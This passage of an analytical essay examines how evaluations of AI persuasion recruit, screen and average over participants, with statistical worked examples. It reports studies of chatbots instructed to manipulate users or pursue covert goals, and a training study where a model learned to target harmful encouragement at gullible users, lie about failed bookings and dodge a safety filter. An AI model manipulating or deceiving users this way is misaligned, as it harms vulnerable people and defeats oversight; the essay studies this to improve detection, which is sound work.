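Only the results for a persuasive aim and for being human come from experiments that changed what people believed. The correlation for intelligence could arise in another way, for example if good experiences with ChatGPT led people both to think it intelligent and to follow its advice. But a causal effect is plausible, because in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment a more competent chatbot gained much more trust without seeming more human.

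Someone who thinks a chatbot is highly intelligent and has no agenda may therefore be easier to sway with a factual argument than someone who thinks it has feelings. This is a guess, because Colombatto and colleagues didn't ask about agendas, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't ask how intelligent the chatbot seemed. A person who thinks a chatbot is highly intelligent might dismiss a warning about its aims, or take it more seriously because an intelligent manipulator is more dangerous.

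## Who the judges are in current evaluations

Colombatto and colleagues compared how conscious ChatGPT seemed to 410 participants with how often those participants took its advice. The largest evaluations of AI persuasion and manipulation have recruited from 10,000 to more than 40,000 people, mostly through paid online panels. Samples that large could show fairly precisely whether people who see a mind in a chatbot are easier to sway. But the evaluators recorded participants' politics, age and sometimes trust in AI, and did not record whether they attributed a mind to the chatbot.

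### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google included some of Akbulut and colleagues' results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a public document about the model's abilities and risks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to mention manipulation or related concepts in such documents, according to the study.

The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In the public policy experiments, each person discussed one of three national issues, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US or a single minimum wage in India. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to an invented campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on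 their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves many users groggy and a slower one that doesn't. They could then give up some of their bonus for a trial.

Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of participants to the one-sided cards, a third to Gemini with a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive, and a third to Gemini with instructions to use manipulative tactics.

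Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 out of 100 had to reach 80, so a move to 79 counted as no change. They counted a belief as reversed if it crossed the midpoint in the direction the chatbot or the cards favoured.

The table gives odds ratios relative to the card readers, for all three countries together. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The first number in each cell is for the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the version given only a covert goal.

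| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money given or staked | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

An odds ratio makes an effect look larger than it is if readers mistake it for a ratio of percentages. In the finance experiments, 327 of 502 people reversed their choice after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 153 of 435 people who read cards. The odds were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87 and 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54, for an odds ratio of 3.44. But the percentages who reversed their choice were 65% and 35%, so the first was less than twice the second.

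The ratios also depend on how well the cards worked. They worked best on health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, so a low ratio there could mean that Gemini argued badly, that the reviews were convincing, or both.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more change in belief or behaviour. In the policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies when instructed to, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief or behaviour, while disparaging a group of people or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed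 to guilt when someone was already resisting.

### What the differences with India show

Akbulut and colleagues compared India, the UK and the US on each outcome in each domain. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of the 12 comparisons in the study's results table. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, donate or pay.

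These comparisons don't show that Gemini had a different effect in India, because they combine the people who talked to it with the people who read the cards. Suppose 45% of British chatbot users and 30% of British card readers reverse their opinion, while the figures in India are 65% and 50%. The countries differ by 20 percentage points, but the chatbot adds 15 points in both. To test whether the effect differs, the researchers would have to calculate it for each country and compare the results. The Indian participants also discussed different policies and funds for different sums of money, so nationality is only one possible explanation for the gaps.

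### Three large experiments on political persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions 76,977 participants, a figure from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). That total counts people once for each of the three experiments they joined. The study had 42,357 different participants, so many took part more than once and may have known what to expect.

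The participants were all UK adults on Prolific who had passed a short writing test. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Across the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, agreement was 9.4 points higher afterward than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the difference was 11.8 points, which is probably the source of the safety report's figure of 12. Combining the most effective model, training and instructions raised the estimate to 15.9 points.

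Telling models to offer facts and evidence worked better than telling them to be persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3), but it also made some of them less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. Giving models personal information about the participant, such as age, party and original opinion, added only 0.43 points.

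For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans through Prolific and a similar platform, CloudResearch Connect, before the 2024 presidential election, and later 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, then had a short conversation with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the one supporting his opponent.

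About 84% of the Americans returned more than a month later. Lin and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the original change in candidate preference remained. That estimate relies on a correlation between each person's immediate and later change. When they compared the groups directly, the remaining difference was about a quarter of the original and not statistically significant.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 Prolific users. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states offer residents. In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a real campaign advertisement. The chatbots had much more time to make their case,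 because the advertisement lasted 43 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

Chen, Kalla and Le counted people who moved into agreement, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far the average rating moved, so those 20 points are not twice the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4. A small change in the average rating can move many people into agreement if they were already close to agreeing.

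Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok was usually the least. Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts gave no overall advantage here. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

| Study | Participants | Screening and dropout | Main result | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 in the US, UK and India | Five exchanges required; quiz on payouts in finance | Odds of reversing a policy opinion about twice those of card readers | AI literacy and attitudes, asked afterwards |
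| Hackenburg and colleagues | 42,357 in the UK | Writing test; 2–4% dropped out once assigned to a group | 9.4 points out of 100 | Trust in AI |
| Lin and colleagues | 5,954 in the US, Canada and Poland | 6–11% did not finish | Almost 4 points out of 100 for Harris voters | Trust in AI, before and after |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | 19,145 in the US | Up to 2% of chatbot users gave no final answer in the first experiment | 20 percentage points on immigration | None listed |

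None of the four studies lists loneliness or mind attribution among its measures, and smaller studies don't supply these measures either. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, asked participants who they thought had created the message and whether AI concerned or excited them. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people how persuasive ChatGPT had been just after it had tried to persuade them, so each participant was both a target and a rater.

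### What participants thought the chatbot wanted

The studies also gave participants very different ideas of what the chatbot was for. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the finance and health experiments that they were trying out a new AI platform. Lin and colleagues told Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed only at the end that it had instructions to favour a candidate. In Chen, Kalla and Le's published example conversation, the chatbot introduces itself as "an AI designed to discuss and persuade".

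These differences could matter a lot, because telling people about a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Lin and colleagues' result may therefore overstate a chatbot's effect on voters who know which side it is on. The result is more relevant to a chatbot that hides its allegiance.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to asking about intent. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "the AI chatbot's main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself". The averages for policy and finance were between 3.5 and 3.8, above the neutral 3, although the chatbot had been instructed to prioritize something else. For health they were 2.7 and 3.0. A link between this rating and persuasion would be hard to interpret because participants gave the rating only after the conversation, and someone the chatbot had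 persuaded might conclude that it had been trying to help.

### Panels and quotas

Members of paid panels choose to answer questions on a screen for money. In Pauketat and colleagues' survey, panel members were more than twice as likely as a representative sample to have talked to a chatbot. Regular participants have also encountered cover stories and debriefings, so some may suspect that a chatbot in a paid study has a hidden purpose.

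They probably pay closer attention too. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Prolific because earlier research had found that its users gave better data than those of other platforms. A chatbot has more chances to persuade someone who reads every argument than someone who is also watching television. A referee for Lin and colleagues' study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, wrote in the published peer reviews that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may also be more open to new arguments. The referee expected distraction and cynicism to weaken the effect in a real campaign.

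Much less is known about the judges' mental health. Guingrich and Graziano classed some of their Prolific recruits as psychologically vulnerable but had no sample of the general public for comparison. The four large evaluations don't list a measure of mental health, so their participants could be more or less anxious or depressed than the people who will use these models.

Researchers often use quotas to make a sample resemble the public. For *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, the survey company Qualtrics recruited 500 members of its panel, with quotas that approximated census figures for age, sex, race and ethnicity. Quotas don't control which members of each group volunteer.

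Suppose half of all adults are under 50, and that 40% of the younger half and 20% of the older half have talked to a chatbot. Then 30% of all adults have talked to one. On a panel, where keen computer users are more common, the shares might be 70% for the younger group and 60% for the older. If 80% of the panel is under 50, a sample without quotas gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68%. A quota that makes the age groups equal lowers this only to 65%, more than twice the true figure.

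Weighting has the same limit. Hackenburg and colleagues call their participants a convenience sample, and they reweighted the results to match the UK population in age, sex and education. The results hardly changed. This is good evidence that having too many graduates or young people didn't distort the average, but it doesn't show whether loneliness or experience with chatbots did. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which effects measured on crowd-workers correlated strongly with effects in representative samples. As they point out, this supports comparisons between models or instructions more than estimates of an effect's exact size.

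An unrepresentative panel gives the wrong average only if the people it has too many of also respond differently. For a characteristic that people either have or lack, the error is:

error = (share in the panel − share in the public) × (effect on people with the characteristic − effect on everyone else)

If experienced chatbot users shifted by 4 points less than other people, a panel with 64% experienced users instead of 29%, as in Pauketat and colleagues' survey, would understate the average shift by 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points. The two groups would have to differ by 6.7 points to change Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4-point result by a quarter.

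The error from mind attribution is likely to be smaller. Even if people who call some existing AI sentient shifted by 10 points more than everyone else, their lower share among Prolific users (11% against 17%) would make the panel's average only 0.6 points too low. Panels may therefore give a reasonable average but include too few people who attribute a mind to AI for researchers to learn much about them from a small study.

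Two samples from the same panel can also differ. Chen, Kalla and Le had no working advertisement for the minimum wage topic because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an earlier Prolific experiment, in which an advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points. The earlier participants were slightly older, included fewer women and were less favourable to immigrants. After the researchers reweighted this group to match the new sample on ten characteristics, the effect fell to 5.9 points. Chance may account for some of the drop, since the original estimate had a margin of error of about 3 points, and the two estimates also used different statistical methods. But the comparison between the advertisement and the chatbots depended noticeably on which Prolific users had signed up.

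### Attention checks as a way of choosing judges

Researchers remove careless participants because people who click at random add noise. Arguments don't affect their answers, so including them also makes a chatbot look less persuasive than it is. But every rule for spotting carelessness also removes some people who were trying.

*A Nation Veering off Course*, a survey of American voters, gives unusually clear figures on who was excluded. The researchers recruited 8,031 people from a Qualtrics panel and excluded 816. They removed 49 for giving the same answer many times in a row, 372 because their answers varied too much or too little, and one for obviously using AI to write answers. The other 394 were among the fastest 2.5% or slowest 2.5% to finish. A rule like that removes about 5% of any sample, however careful its members are. A slow participant may have been distracted, or may be a conscientious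 person who reads with difficulty.

Checks can remove the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Trouble concentrating is a common symptom of depression, so a strict attention check will probably exclude depressed people more often than others. Hackenburg and colleagues' writing test presumably excluded some people who write little or badly, though they use chatbots too. *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism*, a Chinese study of loneliness and trust, excluded everyone who had never used a chatbot, so that novelty would not affect their ratings. Only two of its 100 recruits failed the attention check, but the study can't show how lonely people who are new to chatbots respond. Exclusion rules can also affect countries unequally, as the memory check in Folk and colleagues' study did.

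The timing of an attention check also matters. A check before the conversation changes who takes part, but random assignment still makes the groups comparable. If the check comes after the conversation, the chatbot may affect who passes. For example, if a pushy chatbot irritates sceptical people until they stop reading, a late check removes sceptics from the chatbot group but not from the comparison group. The chatbot then appears more persuasive than it was.

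Dropout creates the same problem, though probably a small one in these studies. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, between 1.4% and 2.0% of the people assigned to each chatbot gave no final opinion, compared with about 0.3% of those who saw neither a chatbot nor an advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the worst plausible case by assuming that people who left had not changed their minds. With 3.5% missing, that assumption would lower an average of 9.4 points to about 9.1.

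### Simulated users

Human participants cost money, and evaluators can't ethically expose them to every kind of manipulation. One substitute is a language model that plays the user. Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations in which the simulated user had high or low expertise and was easy or hard to convince. They measured how often Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic.

| Gemini's instructions | Replies to real people | Replies to simulated users |
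|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | – | 1.9% |

The order is the same for both kinds of user, but the rates are more than twice as high with simulated ones. Akbulut and colleagues think that simulated and real participants probably behaved differently in conversation. That is plausible, since they told the simulated users to reason through the arguments and ask follow-up questions, while the typical participant in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments wrote only 68 words in the whole conversation. A user who keeps asking questions gives a chatbot more chances to apply pressure. But Akbulut and colleagues were also free to give Gemini more adversarial instructions when no real person would read the replies, and this could account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would give Gemini the same instructions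 for both kinds of user.

Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring efficacy. A language model can write that it has changed its mind, but it has no vote to change or savings to lose. Akbulut and colleagues make the same objection to automated tests in general, arguing that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes a belief or an action. Tests such as DarkBench, which is used to find manipulative design patterns in a model's replies, can therefore measure propensity but not efficacy.

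Evaluators also can't use simulation to learn how people with different views of chatbots would react. In Yan and colleagues' simulated conversations, the choice of model to play the users strongly affected how often those users attributed a mind to the assistant. An evaluator who tells a model to play a lonely man who believes chatbots have feelings will learn how that model portrays such a man.

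### Language models as raters

Automated raters are now standard in large evaluations because there are too many conversations for people to read. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to find 466,769 factual claims in their chatbots' messages and another model to check them. The automated claim counts had a correlation of 0.87 with professional fact-checkers' counts, and the automated accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings.

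Manipulation is harder to recognise than a factual claim. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their automated rater on clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled, and it gave the right answer 95% of the time. They then tested it on difficult cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the rater had flagged, and it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

Akbulut and colleagues also had experts label a few of the difficult cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the automated rater and −0.05 with laypeople. The researchers suggest that the automated rater has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. With so few cases and both figures so close to zero, a more cautious reading is that people have no shared standard for borderline manipulation,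 and that the reported rate depends on whose standard the rater follows.

A rater's errors distort the measured rate most when manipulation is rare. Suppose the automated rater catches 94% of manipulative replies but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The same correction that works for human raters then lowers the measured 30.3% only slightly, to (30.3 − 5) ÷ (94 − 5) = 28%. But it cuts the 8.8% for the version with only a covert goal by more than half, to (8.8 − 5) ÷ (94 − 5) = 4%. The 5% is invented, but an evaluator would need the real figure before telling the public how often a model manipulates people without being told to.

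Chen, Kalla and Le used language models both to find possible persuasion strategies and to score conversations for them. GPT-5 mini compared batches of conversations and proposed reasons why some chatbots were more persuasive, which the researchers condensed into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then scored 4,790 conversations on each strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. Urging the user to act, for instance by signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, but citing sources and numbers was not. The strategies themselves may explain little of this pattern. As the researchers acknowledge, a chatbot may adapt its strategy to a receptive user, and it would be natural to ask for a signature from someone who already agrees.

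Using several language models as raters doesn't guarantee a variety of views. Lin and colleagues labelled persuasion strategies by averaging scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which reduces the influence of each model's own quirks but not of any they share. Models can be very alike in their views, at least on consciousness. The nine that Kang and Kim tested reproduced almost none of the disagreement among human readers.

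## What an average over judges can hide, and how to find out

Two chatbots can have the same average effect on a panel and very different effects on the people in it. Suppose one chatbot argues for a policy that people rate from 0 to 100. It raises the ratings of 95% of people by 2 points and those of the other 5% by 40 points, enough to take someone from the neutral midpoint to 90. The average increase is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 points. Another chatbot raises everyone's rating by 3.9 points. An evaluation that reports only averages would rank the two as equal, even though only the first moves 50,000 of every million users by 40 points.

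The average also depends on who signs up for the study. If easily swayed people make up only 1% of a paid panel, the uneven chatbot's average effect there is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 ≈ 2.4 points.

### What 500 people per arm can show

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 500 people to the uneven chatbot and 500 to a comparison group. If ratings in the comparison group have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, here 3.1 points. An evaluator who measured an effect of 3.9 points might therefore report that the chatbot persuades people, while one who measured 2.4 points might find no clear evidence that it does.

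She couldn't learn from either result that a few people had moved a long way. She could look for them by comparing the spread of ratings between arms. The variance of the individual effects is 0.05 × 0.95 × (40 − 2)² = 68.6, so the standard deviation in the chatbot arm should be √(25² + 68.6) = 26.3 instead of 25. This assumes that easily swayed people start with the same mix of opinions as everyone else and that the ends of the scale don't limit how far anyone's rating can move.

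Measured effects and spreads vary by luck, so the table gives the chance that each test would succeed.

| | 5% easily swayed | 1% easily swayed |
|---|---|---|
| True average effect | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Chance of a significant average effect | 67% | 32% |
| Standard deviation in the chatbot arm | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Chance of a significant difference in spread | 21% | 6% |

The 6% is barely above the 5% of experiments that would give a significant result by chance alone. Even when one person in twenty is easily swayed, comparing the final ratings would miss the extra spread about 80% of the time.

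### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines the effect of one conversation rather than another as E[Y_i(c) − Y_i(c′)], where Y_i(c) is person i's outcome after conversation c, Y_i(c′) is the same person's outcome after a different conversation c′, and E is the average over people. Nobody can have both conversations from the same starting point, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so comparing them gives an estimate of the average effect, but it doesn't supply the missing outcome for any one person.

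However large its sample, an experiment that records only final ratings can fail to distinguish a chatbot that changes everyone's rating from one that changes no one's. Suppose that without a chatbot, half of a population would rate a policy at 40 and the other half at 60. A chatbot that moved the first half up to 60 and the second half down to 40 would produce the same overall set of ratings as a chatbot that had no effect.

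Subtracting a person's first rating from their second doesn't isolate the effect on that person, because ratings also change for other reasons. Before and after a conversation, Lin and colleagues asked Canadians how likely they were to vote. Among Carney supporters who had first said 100%, the figure fell by 1.2 points after they talked to a chatbot that supported Carney. Among his other supporters, it rose by 5.4 points. The chatbot probably didn't discourage the first group from voting. Lin and colleagues explain a similar fall in Poland as regression to the mean, since someone who starts at 100% can't go up. Regression to the mean would probably also have produced some of the 5.4-point rise without a conversation.

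### Measuring a moderator before the conversation

An experiment can estimate the average effect within a group of people, such as those who credit chatbots with intentions, if the evaluator identifies the group before the conversation. If she waits until afterward, the chatbot may already have changed who belongs to the group.

Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 10 of its 100 users by 40 points and the rest by 2, and that their earlier views about chatbot minds had no effect on how far they shifted. The 10 are so impressed that they afterwards say the chatbot clearly has a mind. Ten others say the same because they have always thought so. The average shift among these 20 people is (10 × 40 + 10 × 2) ÷ 20 = 21 points, compared with 2 points among everyone else. This comparison would wrongly suggest that seeing a mind made people about ten times easier to persuade, when half of the 20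 saw a mind only because they had been persuaded.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In three experiments, they also filled in a questionnaire about how persuadable they were. Within each experiment, questionnaire scores predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three, scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9-point higher chance of being persuaded. The association came mainly from need for cognition, as people who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant.

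That is some evidence that people differ in a lasting way, but participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so someone who had just changed her answer several times might well describe herself as persuadable for that reason.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows how to avoid this. Participants used the chatbot platform for four weeks before the secret persuasion began, so the researchers could record their trust in it first. The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions added, to estimate how often the chatbot would have found an opening to argue about basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

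The same experiment's headline effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is an average that includes the four in ten participants in the persuasion arm who never encountered the subject of basic income. Assignment to that arm raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If assignment affected only the people who had such a conversation because of it, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the headline figure. That is still only a fifth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

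Asking people whether a chatbot has feelings just before they talk to it may put the idea into their heads. Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking several days earlier, among unrelated questions, or check for it by leaving the questions out for a random part of the sample.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In the cases so far, the chatbot has behaved the same way with everyone, and only the people have differed. A model can also behave differently with different users, and an average over its replies may then hide those differences too.

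Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could cause this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. It replied to simulated users, who gave each reply the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

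In one setting, the model played a therapist to simulated users who were tempted by things such as drugs, theft or violence. Some users rewarded encouragement, and their backgrounds described them as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The other users were described as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and advise the other 98% appropriately. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't say who was gullible.

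Targeting earns a model the most approval. Suppose 98% of users reward only sound advice and the other 2% reward only encouragement. A model that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users and one that always encourages pleases 2%, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone by giving each group what it rewards.

Williams and colleagues then gave their models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. In a travel-booking setting, using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

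These users were language models, and the trained models were small even for 2024. Williams and colleagues thought that repeated training on real users would be costly and, in these settings, possibly unethical. But they pointed to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people rating them.

Hackenburg and colleagues later tested a related idea on real people. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose each chatbot reply from at least 12 candidates. This made two open-source Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point. So training for persuasion worked on humans, but mostly without treating one person differently from another. But the experiment rewarded changes in political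 opinion, while the simulated therapist learned from approval.

Random testing can easily miss a model that targets only certain users. If 2% of users trigger the harmful behaviour, the chance that a random sample of 50 users includes none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Williams and colleagues tested for targeting more directly by comparing replies to two users whose backgrounds differed only in character traits. Evaluators can do the same by sending one request many times and changing only the details about the sender, such as how lonely she sounds or whether she talks to the model as a friend.

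### The case that people respond alike

The 5% who move by 40 points are invented, and there are good reasons to doubt that such people are common.

One reason is that effects in crowd-worker samples correlate strongly with effects in national samples. Hackenburg and colleagues cite comparisons by Alexander Coppock and by Kevin Mullinix and colleagues as evidence for this. The samples differ in many ways, so the results should have differed more if people's characteristics strongly influenced their responses. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which new information moved people's political attitudes in the direction it supported, almost regardless of their starting beliefs or demographics. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck drew a similar conclusion from 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, in which the effects were small whoever saw the advertisement.

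The small gain from personalisation points the same way. If different arguments worked on different people, a chatbot that knew whom it was talking to should have been much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results favour theories in which people respond in similar ways. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious didn't follow its advice on a quiz more often, so mind attribution may not matter as a moderator of factual persuasion.

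I would expect most political persuasion to fit this picture.

Results from two samples can correlate highly even when the averages hide a minority who respond differently. If every effect in a panel were 61% of its national counterpart (2.4 against 3.9, for example), the correlation would be perfect even though every effect was smaller. Comparing samples also tests only the characteristics on which they differ. If both samples contain the same small share of people who want company from a chatbot, their results will match whether or not those people respond differently.

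The argument from personalisation has a similar gap. Tailoring helps when different people need different arguments, but not when they differ only in how easily they are persuaded. If one person shifts by 40 points whatever the chatbot argues and another always shifts by 2, no choice of argument would improve the result for either.

### What the subgroup analyses tested

Some subgroup differences in AI persuasion are large, and the clearest ones depend on people's starting positions. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points, but the effect was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. In their US experiment, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Harris made Harris supporters 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote than one supporting Trump did. The difference was 5.2 points for those who had started below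 100% and 0.5 points for those who had started at 100%. People who are already certain have little or no room to move, so these differences don't necessarily reflect differences in character.

Lin and colleagues also searched for other moderators with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits participants by characteristics such as age or income to find groups in which the chatbot had different effects. They built the forest on one part of the data and estimated the effects on the rest, which guards against chance patterns. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more shifted more. In Poland, it was age, and older people shifted less.

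Lin and colleagues label both analyses exploratory, and the leading moderators differed between the two countries. The forests included about 20 characteristics, among them religious belief, political interest and everyday use of AI, but not mind attribution, loneliness or the wish for company. Trust is a poor substitute for mind attribution, because it was only weakly related to consciousness ratings in Colombatto and colleagues' advice-taking study.

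*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also includes a subgroup analysis of trust, planned in advance. People who had trusted the platform beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.021 for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a large difference in persuasion between the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.039, the size observed, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many participants, or some 26,000.

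*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) suggests that susceptibility may also depend on framing and context, and is not necessarily a fixed trait of the user. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If susceptibility does vary with the situation, someone could be in the easily swayed 5% on the night of a breakup and in the other 95% a month later, so a list of lasting traits would not identify her.

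### What it costs to find a moderator

Detecting a moderator takes more participants than detecting an average effect of the same size, because each subgroup contains only some of the sample. If an evaluator splits her sample into two equal halves, the standard error of the effect in each half is √2 times that of the overall effect. The standard error of the difference between the halves is √2 times larger again, or twice the original. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

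If the evaluator knew exactly who was easily swayed, she would hardly need more people. With 25 of them in each arm of 500, the standard error of the effect on them would be about 7 points, so an effect of 40 would be easy to detect. But a mind attribution questionnaire identifies such people only roughly. Suppose 20% of the top tenth of scorers are easily swayed, compared with 3.3% of everyone else. The average effect is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 points in the top tenth and 3.3 points in the rest, a difference of 6.3.

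| Result to detect, with an 80% chance | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 3.9 points | 650 |
| Difference of 3.9 points between two equal halves | 2,600 |
| Difference of 1.95 points between two equal halves | 10,300 |
| Difference of 6.3 points between the top tenth and the rest | 2,700 |
| The same, if half of each arm comes from the top tenth | 980 |

The last row shows that oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population, cuts the number of conversations by almost two thirds. The evaluator would have to screen about 9,800 people to find enough high scorers, but a few survey questions cost much less than a conversation and its follow-up. She must also weight the results back to the population's proportions before reporting an overall average, because half of her participants come from a tenth of the public.

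An evaluator should choose one or two characteristics of the judges to test as moderators before seeing the results. If she tests 20 characteristics that make no difference, on average one will appear significant at the 5% level. The wish for company and the belief that a chatbot has intentions would be reasonable choices for a companion app, and how intelligent judges think the chatbot is would be a reasonable choice for an app that gives financial advice.

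### Reweighting, quantiles and repeated sessions

Reweighting is cheaper because it uses people who have already taken part. In the panel where only 1% are easily swayed, an evaluator who could identify them would count each of them five times as heavily, which would return the estimated average to about 3.9 points. She would need to ask a national sample the same questions to learn how common such people are in the public. She would also have to assume that the easily swayed people on the panel respond like those who would never join one. In a panel of 500, 1% is five people, so their average effect would have a margin of error of about 31 points. An estimate of 40 would be compatible with anything from 9 to 71.

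Evaluations can report how far people moved, as well as the average, without extra participants. Most already ask for a rating before the conversation, and starting opinions usually predict final ones well. In Lin and colleagues' models, starting preferences and the assigned conditions together explained 94% of the variation in final candidate preference in the United States and 79% in Canada and Poland. Suppose that without a chatbot, the change in people's ratings between the two questions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 15. With 500 people per arm, the two chatbots, each with an average effect of 3.9 points, would then produce these results.

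| | Comparison arm | Everyone moved by 3.9 | 5% moved by 40, the rest by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Median change | 0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 99th percentile of change | 35 | 39 | 53 |
| People who change by more than 40 points | 2 | 4 | 15 |

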